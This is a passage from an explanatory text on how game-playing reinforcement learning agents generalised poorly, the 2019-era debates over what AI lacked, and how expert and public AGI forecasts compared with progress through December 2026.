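Silver and colleagues used the same AlphaZero settings for all three games, except that they adjusted the amount of random exploration to each game's typical number of legal moves. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, describes AlphaZero as the first to show that a program can be both general and strong.

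DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network took in a board of 8 by 8 squares, with 119 numbers for each square, and chose among 4,672 encoded moves. The Go network took in a board of 19 by 19 points, with 17 numbers for each point, and chose among 362 moves, including a pass, so the chess network could not take in a Go position. Chess and shogi are much more alike, since in both the aim is to checkmate a king, and a person who knew one would find the other easier to learn. The shogi network gained nothing from the chess network's training because it also began with random weights.

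AlphaZero was a general learning algorithm, but each player it produced could play only one game. To add another game, somebody had to program its rules, decide how to represent the board and the moves as numbers, and start a new training run. This took far less expertise than writing a strong chess program by hand. Still, AlphaZero's range of games grew much as Alexa's range of skills did, when a person added one.

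### Atari, Dota and StarCraft

Video games are closer to everyday life than board games in some ways, because the player must act quickly, often without seeing everything that matters. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes an earlier DeepMind agent, the deep Q-network, which learned 49 Atari 2600 games using only the screen, the score and the available actions. DeepMind used the same network design and settings throughout but, again, trained a new network for each game. In more than half the games, the agent scored above 75% of a professional tester's level. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball could destroy bricks from behind.

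OpenAI chose Dota 2, in which two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and each team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. In April 2019 OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions two games to none. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the system could play with only 17 of the game's 117 characters and that hand-written rules decided which items to buy. The system also received data about the game directly instead of reading the screen.

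DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player also runs an economy. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players in 2019. Unlike AlphaZero, it began by imitating recorded human games, which alone put it above 84% of players. It then improved by playing against a league of other agents, some of which DeepMind trained to find its weaknesses. Even within this one game, DeepMind trained a separate main agent for each of the three races a player can choose, which have different units.

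All these agents needed far more practice than people do.

| System | Practice | A person, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Atari agent, each game | About 38 days of play | About 2 hours for the professional tester |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million games | About 180,000 games, at ten a day for 50 years |
| OpenAI Five | About 45,000 years of play | 12,000 to 20,000 hours to turn professional |
| AlphaStar, each agent | Up to 200 years of play | Less than a lifetime |

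The figure for OpenAI Five's practice comes from OpenAI (2019), and the estimate beside it for human professionals comes from OpenAI's Greg Brockman, as quoted in The Verge Today's *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches*. By these figures, OpenAI Five played roughly 20,000 to 33,000 times as much as a professional. For AlphaStar, bit-tech quotes DeepMind's figure for a version from January 2019, which trained for 14 days. Fortune's *artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game starcraft 2* (2019) gives the same figure, 200 years, for the final version, which trained for 44 days.

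These comparisons are a little unfair. As Kumaran and Hassabis point out, a person playing Breakout already knows how to bounce a ball off a wall, while the agent starts from nothing. But applying existing knowledge to a new task is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

### How players beat OpenAI Five

In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against its system, OpenAI Five, for four days to find out whether unusual tactics could defeat it. The system won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Berner and colleagues counted games that people abandoned as wins, but the system still won 99% of the rest.

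Chollet nevertheless called the system "very brittle", because players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. This criticism is only partly fair, because although a few people found real weaknesses, nearly everyone who played the system lost. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games, so at most 13 teams can have won more than once.

Chollet's other complaint, that OpenAI Five could not play the full game, is harder to answer. OpenAI spent several weeks training versions with up to 25 heroes. These versions reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes but were not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time for the match, and OpenAI did not know why. Professionals also have to practice a new hero, but they need far less practice than OpenAI Five, which trained on thousands of years of play.

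### Moving the paddle

The most direct way to test what an agent has learned is to change the game slightly. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, did this with Breakout. Their main subject was A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method that DeepMind had published the year before. They trained it on the standard game and then, without further training, had it play four variations:

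- The paddle was a few pixels higher.
- A wall stood in the middle of the screen, so the player had to aim around it.
- The bricks formed a single target that reappeared somewhere else after each hit.
- There were no bricks, and the player had to keep three balls in the air.

Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious AI compared A3C with their own system, the Schema Network. The Schema Network learned cause-and-effect rules about objects, such as what happens when a ball meets a brick, and planned backward from a desired result. It needed a list of the objects on the screen, so they also trained a version of A3C that received this information along with the picture.

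| Version of Breakout | A3C, picture only | A3C, picture and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Not reported | Not reported | 36.3 |
| Higher paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Moving target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

A person would hardly notice the higher paddle, but A3C scored almost nothing with it when its only input was the screen image. A3C had apparently learned which action went with which arrangement of pixels, but not that the paddle sends the ball back.

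The inventors of a rival method ran this test and did not report A3C's score on the standard game, so the size of its decline is unknown, and part of the gap between the two systems may have existed before the paddle was moved. A3C's scores also varied widely from game to game. However, Kansky and colleagues gave A3C an advantage by averaging only its best two training runs out of five. The Schema Network's success shows that these variations did not require human intelligence, although the network was built for a world of simple, clearly separated objects.

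### Sonic on unfamiliar levels

OpenAI tested transfer on a larger scale and included people for comparison. In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) used 58 levels from three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, in which the player runs and jumps through an obstacle course. They set aside 11 levels for testing and left the other 47 for training. The test levels had mostly familiar objects and scenery in new layouts. A player scored 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed.

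Four people practiced on the training levels for two hours, then played each test level for an hour. The agents could train on the 47 levels with no time limit. They then played each test level for a million time steps, or about 18 hours, and could keep learning as they played.

| Player | Average score on the test levels |
|---|---|
| People | 7,438 |
| PPO, trained on the other levels first | 3,128 |
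| Rainbow, trained on the other levels first | 2,969 |
| Rainbow, no earlier training | 2,749 |
| JERK, a simple script | 1,904 |
| PPO, no earlier training | 1,489 |

"Gotta Learn Fast" (2018) tested whether training on some levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog games helped reinforcement learning agents on levels they had not seen. The training doubled the score of PPO, the method used by OpenAI Five, so some skill did transfer. It raised the score of Rainbow, another method, by only 8%. Even after months' worth of play on the training levels, the best agent scored less than half as much as people. Without that training, PPO scored lower than JERK, a simple algorithm that ignored the screen, ran right, jumped at random and repeated whatever had worked best.

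Despite its lower overall average, PPO with earlier training beat the human average on one level, in the Green Hill Zone, by 8,769 to 8,166. On a level of the Hydrocity Zone, it scored only 1,250, compared with 7,146 for people. Some levels were so hard partly because the score rewards moving right, but the player sometimes has to go back to the left for 20 or 30 seconds to get past an obstacle.

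### How many levels an agent needs

Nichol and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning researchers tended to "train on the test set", meaning that they reported an agent's scores on the same levels it had practiced on. An agent can score well on a familiar level by memorizing what to do at each point. Chollet made the same criticism in 2019, writing that such agents had long been "tested on their training data", though he saw growing awareness of the problem since 2017.

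Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of an agent's skill was of this kind. They wrote a simple game called CoinRun, in which the player starts on the left and must reach a coin on the right without touching an obstacle. A program could generate any number of levels. The researchers, also at OpenAI, trained agents on sets of different sizes, always for 256 million time steps, and then tested them on new levels without further training. These are the results for the better of their two main network designs:

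| Levels in training | Success on those levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 98% |

An agent that had almost perfected 100 levels still failed a third of the new ones. This is discouraging, because a person who had finished 100 levels of such a simple game would seldom fail the next because it was unfamiliar. But the gap between familiar and new levels disappeared when the agent trained on enough different levels, so the method doesn't inevitably lead to memorizing. In a second game, where the agent had to find its way through random mazes while seeing only the nearby squares, the gap was still about 12 percentage points after 16,000 levels and disappeared only after 128,000.

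Chollet objected that even a perfect score on CoinRun would show only local generalization, since the new levels come from the same generator as the old ones. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced a successor that added other games, each with generated levels. This made it harder to design a method around one game, but did not require an agent to transfer skill between games.

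### Whether the method is the part that matters

Defenders of this research could object to comparing one network with one person, because the goal was a method that could learn anything, and a method is no less general because each run produces a specialist. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that general methods of this kind had repeatedly beaten hand-built knowledge. OpenAI had expected to need new ideas for Dota 2 but found that it mainly needed scale. It used the same training system to teach a robotic hand to turn a block. Vinyals and colleagues listed personal assistants first among the real-world uses that resemble StarCraft in requiring quick decisions with incomplete information. Kumaran and Hassabis had already imagined telling Google's app, "Okay Google, plan me a great backpacking trip through Europe!"

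Chollet answered with a thought experiment about a program that only stores situations together with good responses, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited practice it could master any video game, because it would eventually store something close to every situation. Its success would depend on the supply of practice and would not show how to cope without it. He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet found a use for AlphaZero outside board games.

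Berner and colleagues expected their method to work in any contest between two teams that a computer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. An assistant's work does not meet this condition, because no simulator could predict how a family would feel about each of 44 million backpacking trips, and no rule scores a trip as a win or a loss. The lack of a simulator and a score was a greater obstacle to using AlphaZero's method in an assistant than any weakness in the method itself.

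Later work supports the defenders where those conditions hold. In mathematics, a program can check whether each step of a learner's proof is valid, much as the rules of chess determine whether each move is legal. AlphaProof, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2025, combined a language model with training like AlphaZero's and solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Researchers also began to train one network for many tasks. In 2022 DeepMind's Gato used a single set of weights to play Atari games, describe pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it had learned the games by imitating specialist agents. SIMA 2, from 2025, was built on Google's Gemini model and could follow instructions in some video games it had not been trained on. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra could handle the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3.

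The same model that plays those games also answers questions and writes software, so it is a general agent in a way that AlphaZero was not. Reinforcement learning contributed to this, since companies use it to train reasoning models. But they apply it to a network that has already learned from an enormous amount of text, whereas AlphaZero started training on each game with random weights. The Breakout agents of 2017 also had no such knowledge to use when researchers moved the paddle.

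## How researchers explained the gap and when they expected it to close

Few people in the field in the late 2010s would have called Alexa or AlphaZero generally intelligent, but researchers disagreed about what was missing. Some thought the field's methods left out something essential about human thought. Others expected those methods to be enough with far more computing power. Alexa's head scientist hoped that experience of the world would make assistants truly smart. A researcher at Oxford questioned whether anyone needed a single general system.

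### Learning how things work

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) gave the most detailed account of what was missing. They argued that people learn by building causal models, which explain why things happen, while the neural networks of the time mostly recognized patterns. A person with a causal model can learn from a few examples and work out what would happen if something changed.

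Lake and colleagues' main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. DeepMind's Atari agent scored less than a tenth as much as a professional tester, despite hundreds of times as much practice. They imagined giving the player a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little. Anyone who can play Frostbite can try this at once because they know how the game works. The agent had learned only which actions led to points, so each new goal would have required more training.

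Lake had already helped build a program that learned the way the paper recommended. It treated a handwritten character as a series of pen strokes. After seeing one example of an unfamiliar character, it had to pick out another copy from 20 candidates, and it was wrong 3.3% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, and the best neural network in the comparison was wrong 8% of the time. But the program's designers had supplied the idea of pen strokes, so it could learn only new characters.

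Gary Marcus, a psychologist, listed ten weaknesses of neural networks in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018). One was that they need many examples to learn. Marcus defined a "schmister" as a sister over 10 but under 21, and pointed out that readers can immediately say whether they have one, while a neural network would have needed many labeled examples. He wanted to combine neural networks with programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, as people do in algebra.

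Boris Katz of MIT criticized the assistants themselves in the same way. In the 1980s he had built a question-answering system called START, and some of its ideas later went into IBM's Watson. In *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they’re doomed* (Knight, 2019), Katz said he was proud of Siri and Alexa but also almost embarrassed, because they were "so incredibly stupid". He explained that people say the same things much of the time, so a program that finds these regularities can respond correctly to most requests without understanding any of them.

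Katz thought more text would not solve this, since babies don't learn to speak from an encyclopedia left in the crib. They see, touch and hear things at the same time, and the combination helps them make sense of all three. Garrett Kenyon, who models the brain at Los Alamos National Laboratory, similarly argued in *Do Computers Really Think?* (Communications of the ACM) that machines would need senses more like human ones.

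This explanation fits the assistants' record well. They did best with the requests people made every day, and Siri's alarm named after a user's back pain is the kind of mistake to expect from a pattern-matching program. The explanation also predicts that the agents in the Breakout experiment would fail when someone moved the paddle.

Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind replied to Lake and colleagues in 2017 with *Building Machines That Learn and Think for Themselves*. They agreed that machines needed causal models, but wanted the machines to learn these with as little human design as possible. Lake and colleagues had left open how much of this knowledge people are born with and how much they learn as infants. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about whether researchers had to build in the missing abilities or whether enough training would produce them.

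### The bitter lesson

On 13 March 2019, the day Katz's interview appeared, Richard Sutton published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, described a pattern that had repeated itself over 70 years:

1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program.
2. The program improves, and the researchers find this satisfying.
3. After a while, the improvement levels off.
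4. Somebody overtakes the program with a simpler method, usually search or learning, that can make use of much more computing power.

Chess programs had followed this course in the 1990s and Go programs 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods had beaten systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract as early as the 1970s. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should build in only the methods that let a machine discover them.

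Voice assistants only partly fit this pattern. Their speech recognizers had already moved from hand-built rules to learning, but developers still defined each intent and slot by hand.

OpenAI based its research program on much the same view. In *AI and Compute* (2018), it calculated that the computing power behind the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), then mostly at OpenAI, measured what language models gained from such increases in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. If the size of the model and the amount of text grew in step, the error followed a simple formula:

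L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

- L is the model's average error in predicting the next token.
- C is the amount of computation used in training.
- C₀ is a constant that sets the scale.

Ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 11%, and a million times as much halves it. The gains are small for the computation added, but they are predictable, which made it easier to justify spending a great deal on the next model.

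The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. Brooks pointed out that people had designed the structure of the most successful image-recognition networks, including the feature that lets them find an object anywhere in a picture. People had also collected and labeled the training data. Chips were improving more slowly than they once had, and the largest training runs used vast amounts of electricity, while a brain runs on about 20 watts. The formula predicts how large a model's error will be but not which abilities the model will have at that level of error, so in 2019 nobody could have used it to show that a model would one day follow instructions or prove a theorem.

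### Giving Alexa eyes

At a conference in early 2019, Rohit Prasad, the head scientist of Amazon's Alexa group, said the only way to make an assistant really smart was to "give it eyes and let it explore the world". Reporters took this as a hint that Amazon was planning a robot.

The idea partly resembled Katz's. An Alexa that could see might have identified which light its owner meant, or detected that a man was clutching his chest. Amazon also had the unusual advantages of devices in tens of millions of homes and a constant supply of requests to learn from.

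The Next Web's *Why Alexa and Siri won't function as robot helpers* (2019) gives two reasons to doubt that voice assistants would work in home robots. First, a robot trained on pictures of homes would still encounter unfamiliar rooms and objects, and it might behave erratically without a general understanding of what a table is for. Second, giving Alexa vision would not improve its understanding of language. If a user asked for the weather on "Monday—no wait, Tuesday", a person would understand, but the article predicts that a smart speaker would fail. Several home robot companies, including the makers of Jibo and Kuri, had recently shut down.

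A broader objection was that a better voice assistant was not necessarily a step toward general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had for decades accused AI researchers of the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that any improvement in a program, however small, is a step along a continuous path to human intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, lists it first among four fallacies.

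Mitchell's list also gives Prasad some support. Another of the four fallacies is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain, and Mitchell took seriously the possibility that a machine would need something like a body to think as people do. Prasad could have accepted that Alexa was not on the path to general intelligence and still argued that cameras and experience would put it on that path.

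In 2023 Amazon put Prasad in charge of a new artificial general intelligence group, which reported to the chief executive. The group built a family of large language models called Nova, and Prasad left the company at the end of 2025. Alexa+ runs on Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. Its general ability thus came from models that were trained mainly on text and developed separately from the assistant.

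### General ability without a general agent

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that AI could become general without there being one general machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he observed that AI research mostly produces services, meaning systems that do a limited job within a limited time, such as translating a document. Designing, training and testing a new AI system are also jobs of this kind, so AI services could gradually take them over. The collection of services could then produce a new one for any task somebody wanted done. It would be as general as a human-like agent, even if no single part of it was general or had long-term goals.

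Alexa's 100,000 skills may resemble the services Drexler described, but none could perform the crucial service of writing another skill, so each had to wait for a human developer. Drexler's proposal addressed the problem of the "big switch statement" because the system would write its own new branches.

The Next Web recommended that Amazon put the Alexa of 2019 into many devices, each with one purpose, because the owner of a talking microwave knows roughly what to say to it. This would have made Alexa less confusing but not more general.

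One objection to Drexler is that some program has to coordinate the services. A request to read out a horoscope and cancel a dentist appointment if the horoscope is bad needs a program that can interpret both parts, and for harder requests that coordinator starts to look like a general agent. A second objection is economic. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems which choose their own actions would outperform passive tools, because they don't have to wait for a person at each step and can choose what to learn from. Drexler could reply that a coordinator with a limited task and a deadline is still a service. Whether that holds depends largely on how long and open-ended the coordinator's tasks become.

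### What the surveys asked

Researchers seldom gave dates with these arguments, but they were asked for dates directly in surveys, a practice much older than Siri. In 1972 Donald Michie polled participants in a lecture series at University College London, and most thought something like human-level AI was at least 50 years away, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019).

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about when machines would match a typical person in most professions. The sample was small and unusual. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, notes that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, whereas 72 had attended a conference on AGI. The conference attendees were more likely to respond (64%, compared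 with 31% overall) and typically gave earlier dates than the other respondents.

In early 2017, Walsh therefore put the same question to authors from mainstream AI and robotics conferences. Grace and colleagues had surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, using their stricter requirement that machines beat people at every task. The table shows the years by which each group saw a 10% and a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

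| Survey | Who answered | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 people, many of them AGI researchers | 2022 | 2040 |
| May–June 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers | 2025 | 2061 |
| January–February 2017 | 200 AI researchers | 2035 | 2061 |
| January–February 2017 | 101 roboticists | 2033 | 2065 |
| Late 2019 | Machine learning researchers | – | 2060 |
| Fall 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2027 | 2047 |

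In the years of Siri and Alexa, mainstream researchers thought there was an even chance of human-level machines by about 2060. Readers of a news article who took Walsh's survey thought there was an even chance by 2039.

Researchers' forecasts varied enormously, and 2061 is the year by which their average put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 50%. Grace and colleagues asked each person for three points, such as the years by which HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and then averaged the curves. The average would also have been 50% if half the respondents had put the chance by 2061 at 90% and the other half at 10%.

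Researchers answered even more cautiously when the question was worded differently. In March 2016, Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI association when "superintelligence" would arrive, meaning an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. None of the 80 who replied chose the next ten years. Two-thirds chose more than 25 years, and a quarter chose never. Walsh, who describes this poll, notes that its four broad options make it hard to compare with other polls.

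### How rephrasing moved the answers

Researchers gave different answers about AGI when surveys asked the same question in two ways, which suggests that their opinions were not firm.

| What differed | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Every task" or "all occupations" (2016) | 45 years | 122 years |
| "Every task" or "all occupations" (2023) | 24 years | 93 years |
| Asked for a year or for a probability (2023) | 17 years | 34 years |
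| Respondent's first degree from Asia or North America (2016) | 30 years | 74 years |

The first two rows are the strangest. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests some reasons for the difference. Respondents asked about occupations had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may also have thought the question was about when employers would adopt the machines, although the wording ruled this out.

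The third row compares two ways of asking when HLMI would arrive. Half the respondents named the year by which it would have a 50% chance of arriving. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within a fixed number of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The second method produced later dates in both 2016 and 2023. Nobody knows which method is more accurate, so both surveys averaged the two.

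A similar effect may have influenced Walsh's results, because respondents had to classify 70 occupations as at risk of automation or not before they reached the question about HLMI. This could explain part of the 21-year difference from Müller and Bostrom's survey, which Walsh attributed to the number of AGI enthusiasts among its respondents. It cannot explain why Walsh's experts gave later dates than the news readers, who had classified the same occupations.

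Researchers gave their longest timelines for automating their own job. In 2016 the median estimate for automating AI research ranged from 80 years among those with first degrees from Europe to 124 years among those with first degrees from North America. These estimates are hard to reconcile with the forecast that machines would do every task within 45 years. When respondents to the 2023 survey were asked to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they most often named one in computing and mathematics.

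### The record to December 2026

It is too early to check the forecast of a 50% chance by 2061. But Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones, and they noted that many of those forecasts could be checked within a decade, which would show how reliable the experts were. That decade ended in mid-2026.

| Milestone | Median forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
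| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Late: researchers in 2023 still expected it only within the next ten years |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do this in 2021 |
| Write a high school history essay that gets a high grade | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2050 | A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek beat the top human score in 2025 |
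| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, and choose which to prove | 2059 | AI solved hundreds of important open problems in 2026, though mostly ones that people had posed |

The forecasts for poker, programming and essays were reasonable, though their dates were a little late. The laundry forecast was too optimistic, and the two for mathematics were wrong by decades.

Researchers' forecasts about AI in mathematics did not become more accurate over time. In the fall of 2023, they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 put the date at about 2054. In September 2026, less than two years after that survey, OpenAI published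 its AI's solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

Todd, a writer on AI, scored several groups' forecasts for the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were among the bolder ones, but he gave such a mathematical result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Forecasters also underestimated progress in software. Most expected that by the end of 2026, models would succeed four times out of five at programming tasks that take a person three hours. Models reached that level in April, and by December they often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

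Some short-range forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for five benchmarks with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters were fairly close on three others and 20 points too low on the fifth, a test of hacking. People seem to have been able to extend a trend for a year, but they did much worse at guessing what a system at the end of a longer trend could do.

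Forecasts for HLMI moved closer mainly after ChatGPT was released. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that researchers who answered surveys in both 2016 and 2019 moved their forecast from 2062 to 2076, although so few people took part in both that the change could be chance. By 2022 the overall forecast had moved only one year closer, to 2060. Over the next year, after ChatGPT's release, it moved 13 years closer. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that prediction markets and models based on computing trends have also moved closer, with central estimates in the 2030s. They also warn that hardly any AGI forecasts have reached their predicted dates, so nobody can tell which forecasters deserve trust.

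### Work that nobody can grade automatically

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. Its staff graded the results by the standards they apply to each other. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models averaged 65%. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) summed up the verdict on whether AI could automate the group's work as "not yet".

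Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two scored about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and fail to see which findings mattered most.

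Epoch AI is one small organization with demanding standards, and many people in ordinary jobs might not meet them either. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the "every task" definition of HLMI. It also shows that models with high benchmark scores can differ considerably in usefulness. Hong and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that benchmarks overrepresent tasks that are easy to grade, and that companies sometimes train their models for the test.

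On a looser definition, the answer is closer to yes. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Mollick answers "almost" for Fable 5.2, with gaps that are harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models. This definition excludes physical work and dealing with people, which make up most of a receptionist's job.

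### Which explanation held up

Sutton's explanation has held up best. In early 2025, Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing time for each answer, and software that lets models act as agents. So far all four have, and all are general methods that benefit from more computing power and don't require researchers to write out everyday knowledge by hand. But computing power was not enough by itself. People also had to invent the transformer and find out how to train models to reason, and AI researchers in 2023 thought cheaper computing had contributed only somewhat more to progress than other factors, such as data and algorithms. Sutton has not claimed that he was proved right, and in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he criticized language models for learning to imitate people instead of learning from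 the results of their own actions.

Lake, Marcus and Katz were right that the systems of 2019 lacked something important. Later results have counted against the stronger claim that the methods behind them could not supply it. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 could use a made-up word in a sensible sentence after being given its definition, which is close to what Marcus had asked for with "schmister". In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon make great advances in mathematics. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

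Their argument that machines need far more data than people still holds. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 146 million by the age of 20. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on some 15 trillion tokens, which is tens of thousands of times as much. Katz's point about babies and encyclopedias is still true of babies, but it was a poor guide to what a machine could learn from enough text.

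Prasad was right that assistants needed a much broader knowledge of the world, but most of it came from text rather than exploring. The charge of a first-step fallacy was fair for Alexa, since Amazon eventually had to replace its intents and slots with a different kind of system. But GPT-2, which looked at least as far from general intelligence in 2019, turned out to be an early step. Dreyfus's warning is a good reason not to assume that progress on one system leads to general intelligence, but it doesn't help us predict which systems will.

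Drexler's prediction is the hardest to judge. Much as he imagined, the assistants of 2026 consist of many narrow functions, and a program that writes software can now add a missing one. But he expected general ability to come from the collection as a whole, and in these assistants the functions are chosen by a single model that can also write essays and prove theorems.

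## What the public believed and where the beliefs came from

Researchers surveyed in the late 2010s typically gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by about 2060. The American public expected them decades sooner. Most people had no contact with AI research. They came across AI in the news and in films, and many talked to Siri or Alexa.

### What people counted as AI

In June 2018, researchers at Oxford surveyed 2,000 American adults about AI (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence*). They gave each person one of four terms at random ("AI", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics") and asked which of ten technologies used it. They did not define the terms, and all ten technologies used AI or machine learning.

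Of the people who were given the term "AI", 63% picked virtual assistants and 55% picked smart speakers, while 64% picked social robots and 56% picked driverless cars. Most did not pick Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging, or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon.

People apparently associated AI with machines that talk or move by themselves. Most of the public recognized AI in the assistants, which mainly matched requests to a list, but not in Google Translate, which was closer to the most important research of the period. Google had begun moving Translate to neural networks in 2016, and the inventors of the transformer, the design behind BERT and GPT-2, first tested it on translation.

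Some of the low figures reflect careless answers. Only 68% of people asked about robotics picked even industrial robots, and Zhang and Dafoe found that respondents who spent too little or too much time on the survey were more likely to leave boxes unticked. They also mention the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling a technology AI once it becomes commonplace. That could explain the result for Google Search, though virtual assistants were commonplace too.

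### An even chance by 2026

Zhang and Dafoe also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human at each task. These tasks include asking the subtle common-sense questions that a travel agent would ask. The table shows the median answers from this survey and from a small pilot survey in July 2017 that asked about "human-level AI".

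| Who answered | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 people, 2018 | 54% | 70% | 88% |
| The 195 with a computer science or engineering degree | 50% | 70% | 73% |
| Pilot survey, 2017 | 44% | 62% | 83% |

Zhang and Dafoe combined the public's answers using Grace and colleagues' method for machine learning researchers, so that the two groups could be compared. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that the public's average forecast reached a 50% probability in 2026, 35 years before the researchers' 2061.

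Part of that difference may come from the definitions, since Grace and colleagues used a stricter one. Zhang and Dafoe doubted that this could explain so large a gap and cited their pilot survey as evidence. But the pilot defined human-level AI as matching "the intelligence of an average human being", which is also a much lower standard than Grace and colleagues'. Walsh's survey is better evidence because it asked everyone the same question, and news readers still gave a date more than 20 years earlier than the experts did.

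The 54% figure is also less exact than it looks. Respondents chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and 54% is the average for those who chose one. The median is also 54%, probably because Zhang and Dafoe seem to have filled in the average for the 13% who answered "I don't know". Of all respondents, 39% put the chance of HLMI within ten years above 60%, 20% put it at 40–60%, and 27% put it lower.

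People who have no idea may also choose an answer near the middle of the scale. Zhang and Dafoe suspected this of answers to another part of the survey, which covered 15 global risks. Taken literally, the average answers implied that about eight disasters, each seriously harming at least a tenth of humanity, would happen within ten years. The HLMI question used similar ranges. A guess of 50% for the next ten years looks like a bold forecast, so this habit would make the public seem more confident that HLMI would arrive soon than it was.

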